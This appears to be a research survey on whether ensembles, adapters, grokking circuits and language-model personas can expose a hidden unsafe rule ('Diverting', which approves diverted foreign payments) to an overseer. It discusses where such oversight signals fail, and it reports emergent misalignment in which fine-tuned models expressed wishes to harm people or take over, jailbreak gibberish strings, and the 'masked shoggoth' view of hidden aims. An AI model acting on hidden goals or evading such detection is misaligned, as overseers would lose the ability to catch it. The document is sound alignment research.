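Where these models come from matters much more to an overseer who wants to know whether the network has learned Diverting. A mask might produce Diverting by removing the part of a safe network that blocks foreign payments. In that case, finding Diverting in the masked network would be evidence about the mask's effect rather than about how the unmasked network behaves.

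As with dropout masks, an overseer could store these masks and weight them by the evidence, but coverage remains a problem. If no part of the network responds to whether an account is unknown, no submodel will either, however different the masks are.

### Errors that an ensemble cannot show

Separately trained networks can also share errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure how much of a language model's epistemic uncertainty an ensemble reveals. For a well-calibrated model, this uncertainty corresponds to the reducible loss, the part of the loss that does not come from randomness in the text. They divide it into two parts:

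average reducible loss of the members = spread + reducible loss of the ensemble

Spread is how much pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss. The paper mainly pools them by averaging the log probabilities and rescaling the result. Spread is zero when the members agree. The paper calls it the visible part because it can be calculated from the predictions alone. The ensemble's own reducible loss is invisible, since comparing the members cannot reveal it.

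Suppose the manager would in fact approve the foreign payment with probability 0.1, as Careful predicts.

| Ensemble | Members' average reducible loss | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and Diverting | 1.27 bits | 0.74 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Two copies of Diverting | 2.54 bits | 0 bits | 2.54 bits |

The second ensemble has twice the error and no disagreement, and adding a hundred more copies of Diverting would not change either figure. In practice, all the members may be too small to represent the truth, or they may all have learned the same mistake from similar data.

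The rate at which two trained networks disagree can be close to their test error. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers twice on the same data with different random seeds. The test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. They prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that a label with 70% of the members' votes is right 70% of the time. For example, if votes split 70 to 30 between two labels, two randomly chosen members disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. With calibration, a randomly chosen member is wrong with the same probability, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Shared errors break the equality, because a unanimous wrong answer adds to the error but not to the disagreement.

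Language models share many errors, even when different organizations train them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests up to 15 models on rough numerical estimates. The average errors of two models on the same question had a mean correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging over models reduced their bias by a factor of 1.00 to 1.65, depending on the question set, while independent errors would have allowed 2.8 to 3.9. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) report that more capable models make more similar errors.

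### Disagreement in larger models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared public language models of many sizes and also trained their own small models, which predict text one character at a time. With N for the number of parameters, they found

spread ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces spread by 17% to 37%. The reducible loss that spread doesn't capture fell faster in every family of models, by roughly 32% to 53% per tenfold increase, so spread makes up a growing share of reducible loss as models get larger. The size of this share depends on an uncertain estimate of the irreducible loss, but the exponents for spread do not.

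These results weaken the case that implicit ensembling explains the falling disagreement. Larger language models also make better predictions, so they would disagree less even if they contained no hidden predictors. The trend may not help with safety either, because these figures are averages over ordinary text, and a rule like Diverting could be disastrous on a few inputs that barely affect the average.

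### The cost of shared training

Late branching makes an ensemble cheaper by training one model part of the way and then continuing with several copies, each of which sees the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their character-level models. If b is the amount of training before the branch and T is the total, then

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

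For a pair of models, sharing half the training saves a quarter of the total computation.

| Training shared | Computation saved for a pair | Predicted loss of spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 8% |
| 12.5% | 6% | 34% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

Disagreement between the models falls quickly at first, with about a third of it gone after an eighth of the training. It apparently depends a good deal on what is settled early in training.

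The formula describes only the range tested. The latest branch came 62.5% of the way through training, so the figure for 90% is an extrapolation. At 100%, the formula gives a loss of 86%, but the true loss must be 100% because copies with no separate training are identical. The researchers also branched from only one original model of each size, so they could not measure how much the result varies between training runs.

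Low-rank adapters reduce disagreement further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze models 62.5% of the way through training and trained two adapters on the remaining data. The spread between the adapted models was a quarter to a half of the spread between branches that could change every weight. On one set of text, the adapted models' spread was 9% to 18% of that between independently trained models. Larger adapters predicted better, but even the largest produced less than half the spread of full branches. The adapters also used a different training recipe, so their limited size may not be the only cause of the smaller spread.

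*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) treats several adapters on one frozen model as samples from a posterior and uses their disagreement to measure the model's epistemic uncertainty. If the frozen model has learned something false, the adapters may all inherit the error, in which case they won't disagree about it and the measured uncertainty will be zero.

In another experiment, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues copied the network late in training, then trained the copy both to predict text and to differ from the original. Disagreement between the models rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but their worse predictions offset 93% to 106% of the gain from pooling. The copy's loss rose by at least 0.016 bits per character, so over 10,000 characters Bayes' rule would multiply the odds against it by about 2¹⁶⁰. Most of the extra disagreement came from making one model worse rather than from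 finding another good explanation of the data.

### Results that favor cheap ensembles

The best results for adapters come from Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision model on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and tested whether the model's confidence could separate these photographs from pictures of house numbers. The detection score in the table is the percentage chance that a random CIFAR-100 photograph gets higher confidence than a random house-number picture. Both ensembles have 16 members.

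| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all weights trained | 76.6% | 14.5 points | 76.4 |
| One network with an adapter | 79.6% | 1.4 points | 85.9 |
| Ensemble, all weights trained | 79.8% | 10.0 points | 74.8 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 82.5% | 3.5 points | 89.9 |

The adapter ensemble used about one fourteenth as many parameters as the full ensemble. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, its members also disagreed with one another more often.

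This comparison differs from the one for language models, so the apparent contradiction between their results may not be real. Every member of Mühlematter and colleagues' full ensemble started from the same pretrained network, so the ensemble lacked any disagreement that separate pretraining would have provided. Much of the improvement came from using adapters at all, since a single network with an adapter had better calibration and detection than the full ensemble. The detection test used confidence rather than disagreement between members.

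Developers can also make adapters more diverse. *POETS* (2026) reports that adapters disagreed more when they had a higher rank, which allows more complex changes, and when each was trained with a different random weighting of the data. But the adapters still share the same pretraining.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how shared pretraining affects reward models, which score a language model's answers. For every task and model size, they produced 25 reward models by pretraining five models from scratch and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. On two of the tasks, however, two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

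Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately were also harder to exploit when a language model searched for high-scoring answers, but their members still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the ensemble's helpfulness score, the assistant overused formulaic answer formats because every member scored them too highly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar limit for two models trained to judge answers, which shared a base model and differed only in the random seed for later training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge was equivalent to only 0.11 of an additional independent judge.

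### Random changes to the weights

The least compute-intensive way to get a different model from a trained network is to add random noise to its weights. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) warns that enough noise to create diversity would also hurt accuracy. But Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that large pretrained language models often tolerate such noise and may even improve. In tests on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that improved performance on a task grew with model size. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on other tasks. Gan and Isola therefore suggest thinking of a pretrained model as a distribution over models that includes many specialists.

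The method creates up to 5,000 altered copies, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples and takes a majority vote on their answers. With a three-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics to 86.7%. The vote corrected wrong answers to 12.3% of the questions, but for another 19.0% it only fixed the format of an answer that was already right.

The specialists are also less common in some models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, with 300 random changes at several noise levels, and kept the best 20. The search found specialists in 12 of the models, and on average only a fifth of the selected changes still helped on new questions.

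In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) show that the gains do not require specialists near the original weights. They left the model unchanged and gave each "copy" its own fixed set of random numbers, one to add to each token's logit (a token is a word or piece of a word). Selecting the best copies and taking a vote raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 63.3% to 81.3%. Changing all the weights instead gave 74.7% with the same number of copies. Varied outputs, selection and voting were enough to produce the improvement, although the paper does not rule out useful structure near the original weights.

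They also examined what small changes to the weights do. For weights θ, random noise ε and noise level σ,

logits(θ + σε) ≈ logits(θ) + σ J ε

where J contains the sensitivity of each logit to each weight. At the noise level in their experiments, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which the noise changed the model's preferred next token. It also gives the variance of a logit across copies:

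variance ≈ σ² × (sum of the squared sensitivities of that logit)

As with dropout at a fixed rate, the formula does not include the amount of training data, and the researcher chooses σ. The researcher uses evidence only when selecting which copies to keep.

A copy of the network with fixed additions to its logits is a complete rule, but such copies can differ only in how much they favor some tokens over others in general. Diverting gives approval a probability of 0.9 for both domestic and unknown foreign accounts. If the original network is Diverting, an addition that lowers this to 0.1 for the foreign account also lowers it to 0.1 for the domestic one, so no copy behaves like Careful. The copies also disagree exactly as much about a routine domestic payment as about the dangerous foreign one.

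Noise in the weights can affect the two payments differently because the sensitivities in J depend on the input. But selecting copies for higher scores on familiar tasks cannot favor Careful over Diverting, because the two rules give the same answers on those tasks.

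## Do memorizing and generalizing circuits act as rival hypotheses?

Masks, adapters and random noise all alter a network to produce a second rule, so the alteration may have created that rule. Small networks trained on arithmetic offer more direct evidence, because researchers have watched two ways of fitting the same examples develop side by side in an unaltered network, one that memorizes the examples and one that computes the answers.

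### Two circuits in one network

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tables of arithmetic operations. Long after a network had fitted all its training examples, its accuracy on unseen examples sometimes jumped from chance to perfect, an effect they called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

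The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and gives each possible answer c a logit of roughly

logit of c = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), summed over five values of k

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single wave with k = 1 would barely separate the candidates, because an answer off by one would score 0.998. With the network's five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and equal coefficients, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

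Nanda and colleagues then ran two tests on the network at earlier stages of training. In one, they kept only these five waves in the logits to see how well the general method worked alone. In the other, they removed only these waves and measured how well the rest of the network fitted the training examples.

| Passes through the data | Five waves alone | Everything else, on training examples | Whole network, on new pairs |
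|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Poor | Improves | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to improve | Gets worse | Poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps improving | Levels off | Suddenly improves |

The general method was therefore in place well before it determined the answers to new pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to "noise" from the memorized answers drowning out the general method. Nanda and colleagues say the final cleanup happened because weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, removed the memorizing components. By the end, the network had no memorized answers to fall back on. When the researchers blocked the directions that the general method uses, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess among 113 answers.

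### Why one circuit replaces the other

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the switch. In their simplified model, each circuit has a strength, and the network adds up the results:

logits = w_G × (generalizing circuit's logits) + w_M × (memorizing circuit's logits)

Once a network gets every training example right, larger logits lower the loss further, but they require larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller parameters, and training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other. If the network also learns the more efficient circuit more slowly, the result is grokking.

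A circuit that computes sums needs nothing extra for a new example, while a memorizing circuit has to store it. To produce logits of a given size, memorizing should therefore need smaller parameters than generalizing on very small datasets and larger ones on large datasets, with a critical size in between. To check how parameter size depends on dataset size, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorize, and others on enough data that they almost purely generalized. For logits of a given size, the parameters of the memorizing networks grew with the dataset, and those of the generalizing networks did not.

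The theory also predicted that grokking can be reversed. The researchers trained networks on the full addition table, then continued training them on only a small part of it. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from perfect to near zero. As predicted, the drop was sharp and came at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay.

Near the critical dataset size, the theory allowed a network to end up with both circuits but did not require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six finished with middling accuracy on new pairs, such as 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before they generalized fully.

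A network in this state contains two rules that both fit the training data but disagree elsewhere. It looks like the mixture that safety proofs need, but the formula adds the two rules' outputs, which is a problem for treating the network as that mixture.

### Adding logits is not averaging predictions

A mixture averages probabilities. Circuits that write to the same output add logits, and since a logit is a logarithm, adding logits multiplies probabilities. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) gives the two formulas side by side. With pᵢ(y) for the probability that circuit i alone would give to output y, they are

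mixture: p(y) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(y)

added logits: p(y) ∝ p₁(y) × p₂(y) × … × pₙ(y)

Adding two circuits' contributions to the logits combines them as a product of experts, whereas a mixture averages their probabilities. For a choice between two outputs, the logarithm of the odds is the difference between their logits. Suppose one circuit contributes +6 to the log-odds of approving a payment and another contributes −2. Alone, the first would approve with a probability of 99.8% and the second with 12%. Adding their contributions gives log-odds of +4, or a probability of 98%, while an equal mixture gives 56%.

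| Log-odds from the two circuits | Approval, logits added | Approval, equal mixture | Chance of a query under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 and −2 | 98% | 56% | 88% |
| +2 and +2 | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The network's output is the same in both rows, although the circuits conflict in the first and agree in the second. The second row also shows that a sum can be more confident than any of its parts. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) describes this as an advantage of products, since many vague experts can combine into one sharp prediction. Rescaling the strengths to sum to one gives a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, which *Softplus Regressions and Convex Polytopes* (2016) calls a logarithmic opinion pool. This still isn't a mixture. In the first row, it would give log-odds of +2, or 88%, far from the mixture's 56%.

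Adding the two circuits' logits also accounts for the long plateau before grokking. Suppose that for a new pair the generalizing circuit gives the right answer a logit of 5, the memorizing circuit gives some wrong answer a logit of 8, and every other logit is zero. The network then gives the wrong answer a probability of 92% and the right one 5%. An equal mixture of the circuits' separate predictions would give them 48% and 29%, so the right answer would be easy to see.

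A mixture also limits the influence of each member. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 can change the probability of an output by at most 0.01, but a sum of logits has no such limit. If Careful contributes −2.2 to the log-odds of approving the foreign payment, it alone would give a 10% chance of approval. If a second circuit contributes +6 on this one input, the total is +3.8 and the chance rises to 98%.

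That second circuit could have added zero to the log-odds on every familiar payment. The training loss wouldn't penalize it, because it wouldn't change those predictions. Only weight decay, or interference with something useful, would shrink it. In a mixture, by contrast, a hypothesis that gives log-odds of zero on those payments makes the same predictions as Coin toss, which lost almost all its weight after twenty approvals.

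Real networks follow the formula only approximately, because circuits also feed into one another and many models rescale their activations just before the output. Still, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found additive mechanisms for factual recall in language models. Several mechanisms contribute to the right answer, and none is sufficient alone. For example, one circuit might raise the logits of everything associated with Italy and another the logits of every capital city, so that Rome gets the highest logit. These two circuits aren't rival hypotheses about the capital of Italy, because neither is a rule for answering the question.

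### Taking the sum apart

If the circuits' logits add, an overseer can recover each circuit's prediction by ablation, which means removing one circuit and running the rest. Several experiments have come close to doing this in networks that have to both memorize and generalize.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without regularization, the networks learned the false labels and still answered nearly all new pairs correctly. The neurons fell into two groups, one with the wave-like weights of the general method and one without. When the researchers removed neurons from the second group first, the network forgot the false labels but stayed accurate on new pairs. Removing the wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect.

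With weight decay, the memorizing neurons almost disappeared during training. The network then gave the true sums for the mislabeled pairs, although its training data had never included those answers.

A network can also contain a good rule that its answers don't show. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, replaced up to 80% of the training labels, which sharply lowered the networks' accuracy on new pairs. When they kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights, accuracy became nearly perfect. The parts they removed mainly reproduced the false labels.

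But this split is not exact, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its inputs, so the outputs of the two parts don't add up to the original network's output. The filter produces a rule that works well by itself, but doesn't show how much that rule contributed to any particular answer. Liu and Lu also tried sorting whole neurons into the two groups, which helped much less because the general method was spread across neurons that also memorized.

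Most of these methods depend on knowing the answer in advance. Nanda and colleagues identified the five waves in the finished network, then looked for them at earlier stages, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism. Liu and Lu's filter works because waves solve modular addition. Their score for sorting neurons assumes nothing about waves, but the procedure still uses accuracy on correctly labeled examples to decide how many neurons to keep. An overseer looking for Diverting would have no labeled examples of the payments on which Diverting misbehaves.

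Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, needed less prior knowledge. Their networks had to find the product of three hidden entries in a list of 40, each +1 or −1. The researchers removed the neurons with the smallest weights as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large share of the 1,000 neurons, but afterwards six or eight were enough.

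This method finds the subnetwork that currently controls the output, but an overseer needs to find the one that doesn't control it yet. The neurons that eventually took over had weights of ordinary size until shortly before the switch, so weight size would have given little warning.

The label "memorizing" can be too simple. In a separate test on modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that accuracy on test pairs was above chance before grokking. This accuracy matched the share of test pairs that appeared in reverse in the training data, which suggests that the network had already learned that a + b equals b + a.

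### When circuits depend on each other

Language models are a harder test, because two rules may share parts. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studied BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The shortcut of answering "yes" when the sentences share many words does well on this task, but it fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

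The researchers removed half of the model's components, choosing them so that the remaining subnetwork imitated the full model on familiar examples. They did this with 12 random seeds. The subnetworks' accuracy on familiar data was always within about three percentage points of the full model's, but their accuracy on pairs designed to defeat the shortcut varied widely.

| | Subject and object swapped | Conclusion taken from an "if" sentence |
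|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

The lowest score on the "if" sentences was 4.1%. These were trained only to match the original model, unlike the masks that Kirsch trained to differ, so they varied even though training didn't reward variety. Comparing them on a new pair of sentences doesn't require knowing the right answer, and their disagreement could prompt a query.

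Agreement among the subnetworks would be less reassuring. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed 70% of the model's components, nearly all the subnetworks followed the shortcut on almost every type of difficult pair. A learner that compared only those subnetworks would see them agree on wrong answers, even for swapped sentences that the full model usually judged correctly.

All the subnetworks shared the same nine attention heads, components that move information between words, so they were not separate rivals either. Four of these heads linked words that occur in both sentences, as the shortcut requires. Removing just one of them lowered accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7% to 45.4%, and removing three lowered it to 3.6%, while accuracy on familiar data fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. If the shortcut and the better rule were competitors, removing these heads should have helped the better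 rule instead.

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns the shortcut and then adds heads that use its results. The number of components needed to match the model on difficult pairs rose as the model learned to generalize, whereas in Merrill and colleagues' networks that number fell. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar patterns in RoBERTa and GPT-2 but caution that much larger models may generalize differently.

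Memorization can in turn depend on the general method. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition with 5% false answers. For the examples with false answers, they read off the digit predicted at each layer. The prediction was the true first digit about half the time at the second layer, but almost always the memorized false digit by the third.

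In another task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model must identify the mentor to work out the answer. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the activations, the models also became worse at recalling memorized false answers, even though recalling them shouldn't require identifying the mentor.

Ablating one circuit in such a model changes the other's input, so the remaining prediction may not match anything the intact network computed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also questions the idea that one circuit replaces another. The grokked transformers it studied followed the same reasoning paths as those that had not grokked, and grokking only brought memorized facts into existing circuits.

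### What sets a circuit's strength

The loss corresponds to the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and weight decay to the prior, only for a complete setting of the parameters. The circuit strengths w_G and w_M are properties of one such setting, and there is no reason to treat them as posterior weights.

Varma and colleagues prove a formula for how their simplified model divides strength between circuits that give the same logits on the training data. In their simulation, the memorizing circuit needs parameters twice as large for the same logits, and the formula gives the generalizing circuit eight times the strength. Doubling the weight decay leaves this ratio unchanged, whereas it would square the prior odds if weight decay acted as a prior over two rival settings. Under other assumptions about how logits grow with parameter size, the circuit that needs smaller parameters for the same logits receives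 all the strength.

Later results further weaken the link to evidence. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay, in networks whose parameters grew as they generalized. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) produced grokking with other kinds of penalty. However, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width all grokked at a similar parameter size. Varma and colleagues had acknowledged that grokking can occur without weight decay, and suggested that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola found that support for the competing explanations varies across tasks and architectures.

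Factors other than evidence and prior plausibility also affect whether a network memorizes or generalizes. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) shows that when there is barely enough data to generalize, a small learning rate (the size of each training step) is more likely than a large one to lead to the general solution.

A true posterior would compare complete networks. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) uses a formula in which, for n training examples, the posterior mass around a solution is roughly proportional to

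exp(−(nL + λ log n))

L is the average loss, and λ is lower for solutions that tolerate more changes to their parameters. Suppose a wrong rule has an average loss 0.01 higher than the right rule's, but its λ is lower by 5. The wrong rule has more posterior mass than the right rule at 1,000 examples, but less at 10,000 because evidence has accumulated against it.

For simple networks, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* finds that generalizing solutions dominate this posterior, while training dynamics determine when a network reaches them. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) finds that generalizing solutions fill a much larger volume of parameter space than memorizing ones. So during the plateau, a Bayesian learner that weighed whole networks could already favor the general rule while the trained network still relied on memorized answers.

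### What happens after a correction

Researchers can get separate predictions from circuits when they know the task well and the circuits hardly depend on each other, as in Doshi and colleagues' networks. The circuits also persist from one input to the next.

But a mistake that would discredit a fixed rule like Bad may not eliminate a memorizing circuit. If developers add the corrected answer to the network's training data, the circuit can store it. The circuit then fits all the data again, though with slightly larger parameters, and its answers to other new inputs may be as bad as before.

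Those answers are also largely arbitrary. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks from different random starts on the same random labels, and the networks made different predictions on new images. Networks that had generalized made more consistent predictions. Disagreement between separately trained copies can therefore reveal memorization, but it may not reveal a general rule such as Diverting.

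There is also no guarantee that a network contains a correct circuit. With too little data or too many false labels, Doshi and colleagues' networks memorized everything and answered new pairs at chance, and the experiments give no reason to expect that these networks contained a correct circuit. Even with plenty of data, the safe rule may not be the more efficient one. Careful must check whether the account is foreign and unknown, and Diverting does not. If this check makes Careful the less efficient circuit, training could strengthen Diverting until nothing of Careful remains for comparison.

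## Is a language model a mixture of personas?

At least in theory, personas are closer to a true mixture than circuits that add their logits, because the best prediction for an unsigned text is a weighted average of the predictions for each possible author.

### From authors to characters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a small example where the training data are a mixture of personas. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and lists ten statements the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network on them without author labels.

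Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with type A, 33% with type B and 36% only with type O. A linear model could identify the type of author from the network's activations at the fifth token of an article with 98% accuracy. If each token is one statement and the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, Bayes' rule would do no better, because a type-O author sometimes writes five type-A statements in a row. Andreas could also control the type of author. When he started the network from its average activations for type-A articles, it produced type-A statements 89% of the time.

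Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, adopt a distinction that the pseudonymous writer janus drew in 2022 between a simulator (the model and the procedure that samples text from it) and simulacra (the characters in the text). They illustrate it with a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers yes-or-no questions and finally names the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The object was never fixed in advance, and each answer only narrowed the possibilities. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the character a chatbot plays when it talks to the user is also not fixed in advance, and that the conversation only narrows the possible characters. They take no position on whether the network represents those characters separately.

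Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, tested part of this idea on seven pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further as an assistant. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, as a good model of the human population should. The assistants predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well. Kang and colleagues conclude that assistant training largely fixes the personality, whereas a base model adapts it to the context.

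Their test compares overall distributions of text, so it can't show that a base model contains separate personas.

### The persona selection model

In these accounts, personas explain the text in the prompt. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to training. It proposes that a language model learns a distribution over personas during pretraining. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into a product, then updates this distribution for the Assistant, the character who answers the user. Each training example shifts weight from personas who would not have given the example's answer to those who would.

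This brings personas closer to the hypotheses that mixture guarantees require. A guess that the Assistant is honest, or that it only pretends to be, has implications for how it will respond to every future request, including kinds that training never covered. These guesses are rival rules for generalizing, and training selects between them based on the data.

Suppose developers train a model on answers that contain insecure code. The table uses invented numbers to show what the theory predicts when users did not ask for insecure code and when they did.

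| Persona | Prior weight | Chance of insecure code, unasked | Weight after two examples | Chance of insecure code, when asked | Weight after two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Careless | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Marks and colleagues qualify their account in several ways. Post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling a tool. The Assistant need not be one coherent character, because training still produces a distribution over personas, which the conversation narrows further. The model may simulate the Assistant badly, and it sometimes stops simulating it altogether. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does.

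### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code have expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. A similar but harmless effect occurred in a model trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

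*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) measured the effect in three open models that had learned to give bad medical advice. Each model answered each of 24 open-ended questions 50 times, and another model judged the answers. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 12.6% for the 14-billion-parameter model, 10% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

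A Bayesian update on thousands of examples should leave the helpful persona with almost no weight, so these rates look low. They can still fit the theory if most of the weight went to a persona who gives bad medical advice but is otherwise decent. That persona and a thoroughly malicious one predict the training answers equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value, as it did for Careful and Diverting.

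The last two columns of the table correspond to a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers keep the same insecure code in the training data but change the user's request to ask for insecure code. Models trained this way do not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, rather than learning to bully as they would if praised for real bullying.

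One reader of their post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so if the models had stayed benign, that could also have been explained as a correct inference about the code's author. A co-author replied that the training examples, unlike ordinary careless code, contain vulnerabilities inserted for no apparent reason, and that the theory predicts only that malicious behavior becomes more common. The reply is reasonable, but nobody had measured how strongly such code indicates malice in the pretraining data, and without that measurement the theory can predict the direction of the change but not its size.

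### One vocabulary for many characters

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside networks. Chen and others found directions in the activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. Adding such a vector to the activations makes the model show the trait, and prompts and training data can also shift the activations along that vector. In GPT-4o, Wang and others found a "toxic persona" feature that largely controls emergent misalignment. The feature is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

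Lu and others identified an "Assistant axis", a direction in a model's activations that measures how much its current character resembles an AI assistant. The Assistant is at one end, near helpful human professionals. Pushing activations toward the other end makes a model stop responding as an AI assistant, and emotional conversations can have a similar effect. The same axis exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

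*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, which supports the view that post-training reuses what the model learned in pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) likewise reports that a probe detects emotions in base models as accurately as in their tuned versions.

Reused directions are weaker evidence for a list of hypotheses than for a shared set of traits, because each direction measures one trait and a persona combines many. A network could store a few dozen directions and assemble characters from them as needed, without a separate mixture weight for each complete character, much as Shai and colleagues' transformers kept separate beliefs about each hidden source. Training also does more than shift mixture weight between fixed characters. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language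 Models?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning in one model family strengthened the effects of persona attributes in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

Some behavior does not look like any character's. Marks and colleagues mention models that rank 9.11 above 9.9, and one that called "3 + 5 = 8" incorrect and then correct in the same reply. Certain near-gibberish strings also make models comply with harmful requests, although no plausible person would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute all this to errors in simulating a character, just as a novelist's character may get a fact wrong because the novelist does. The explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any behavior that fits no character could be called a simulation error.

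### Is anything behind the characters?

A deceptive hypothesis might be one of the personas or lie outside the set. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether personas account for all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behavior. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. Shanahan and colleagues hold a similar view of base models, which they describe as "role-play all the way down". At the other end is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has alien aims and plays the Assistant only while this serves them.

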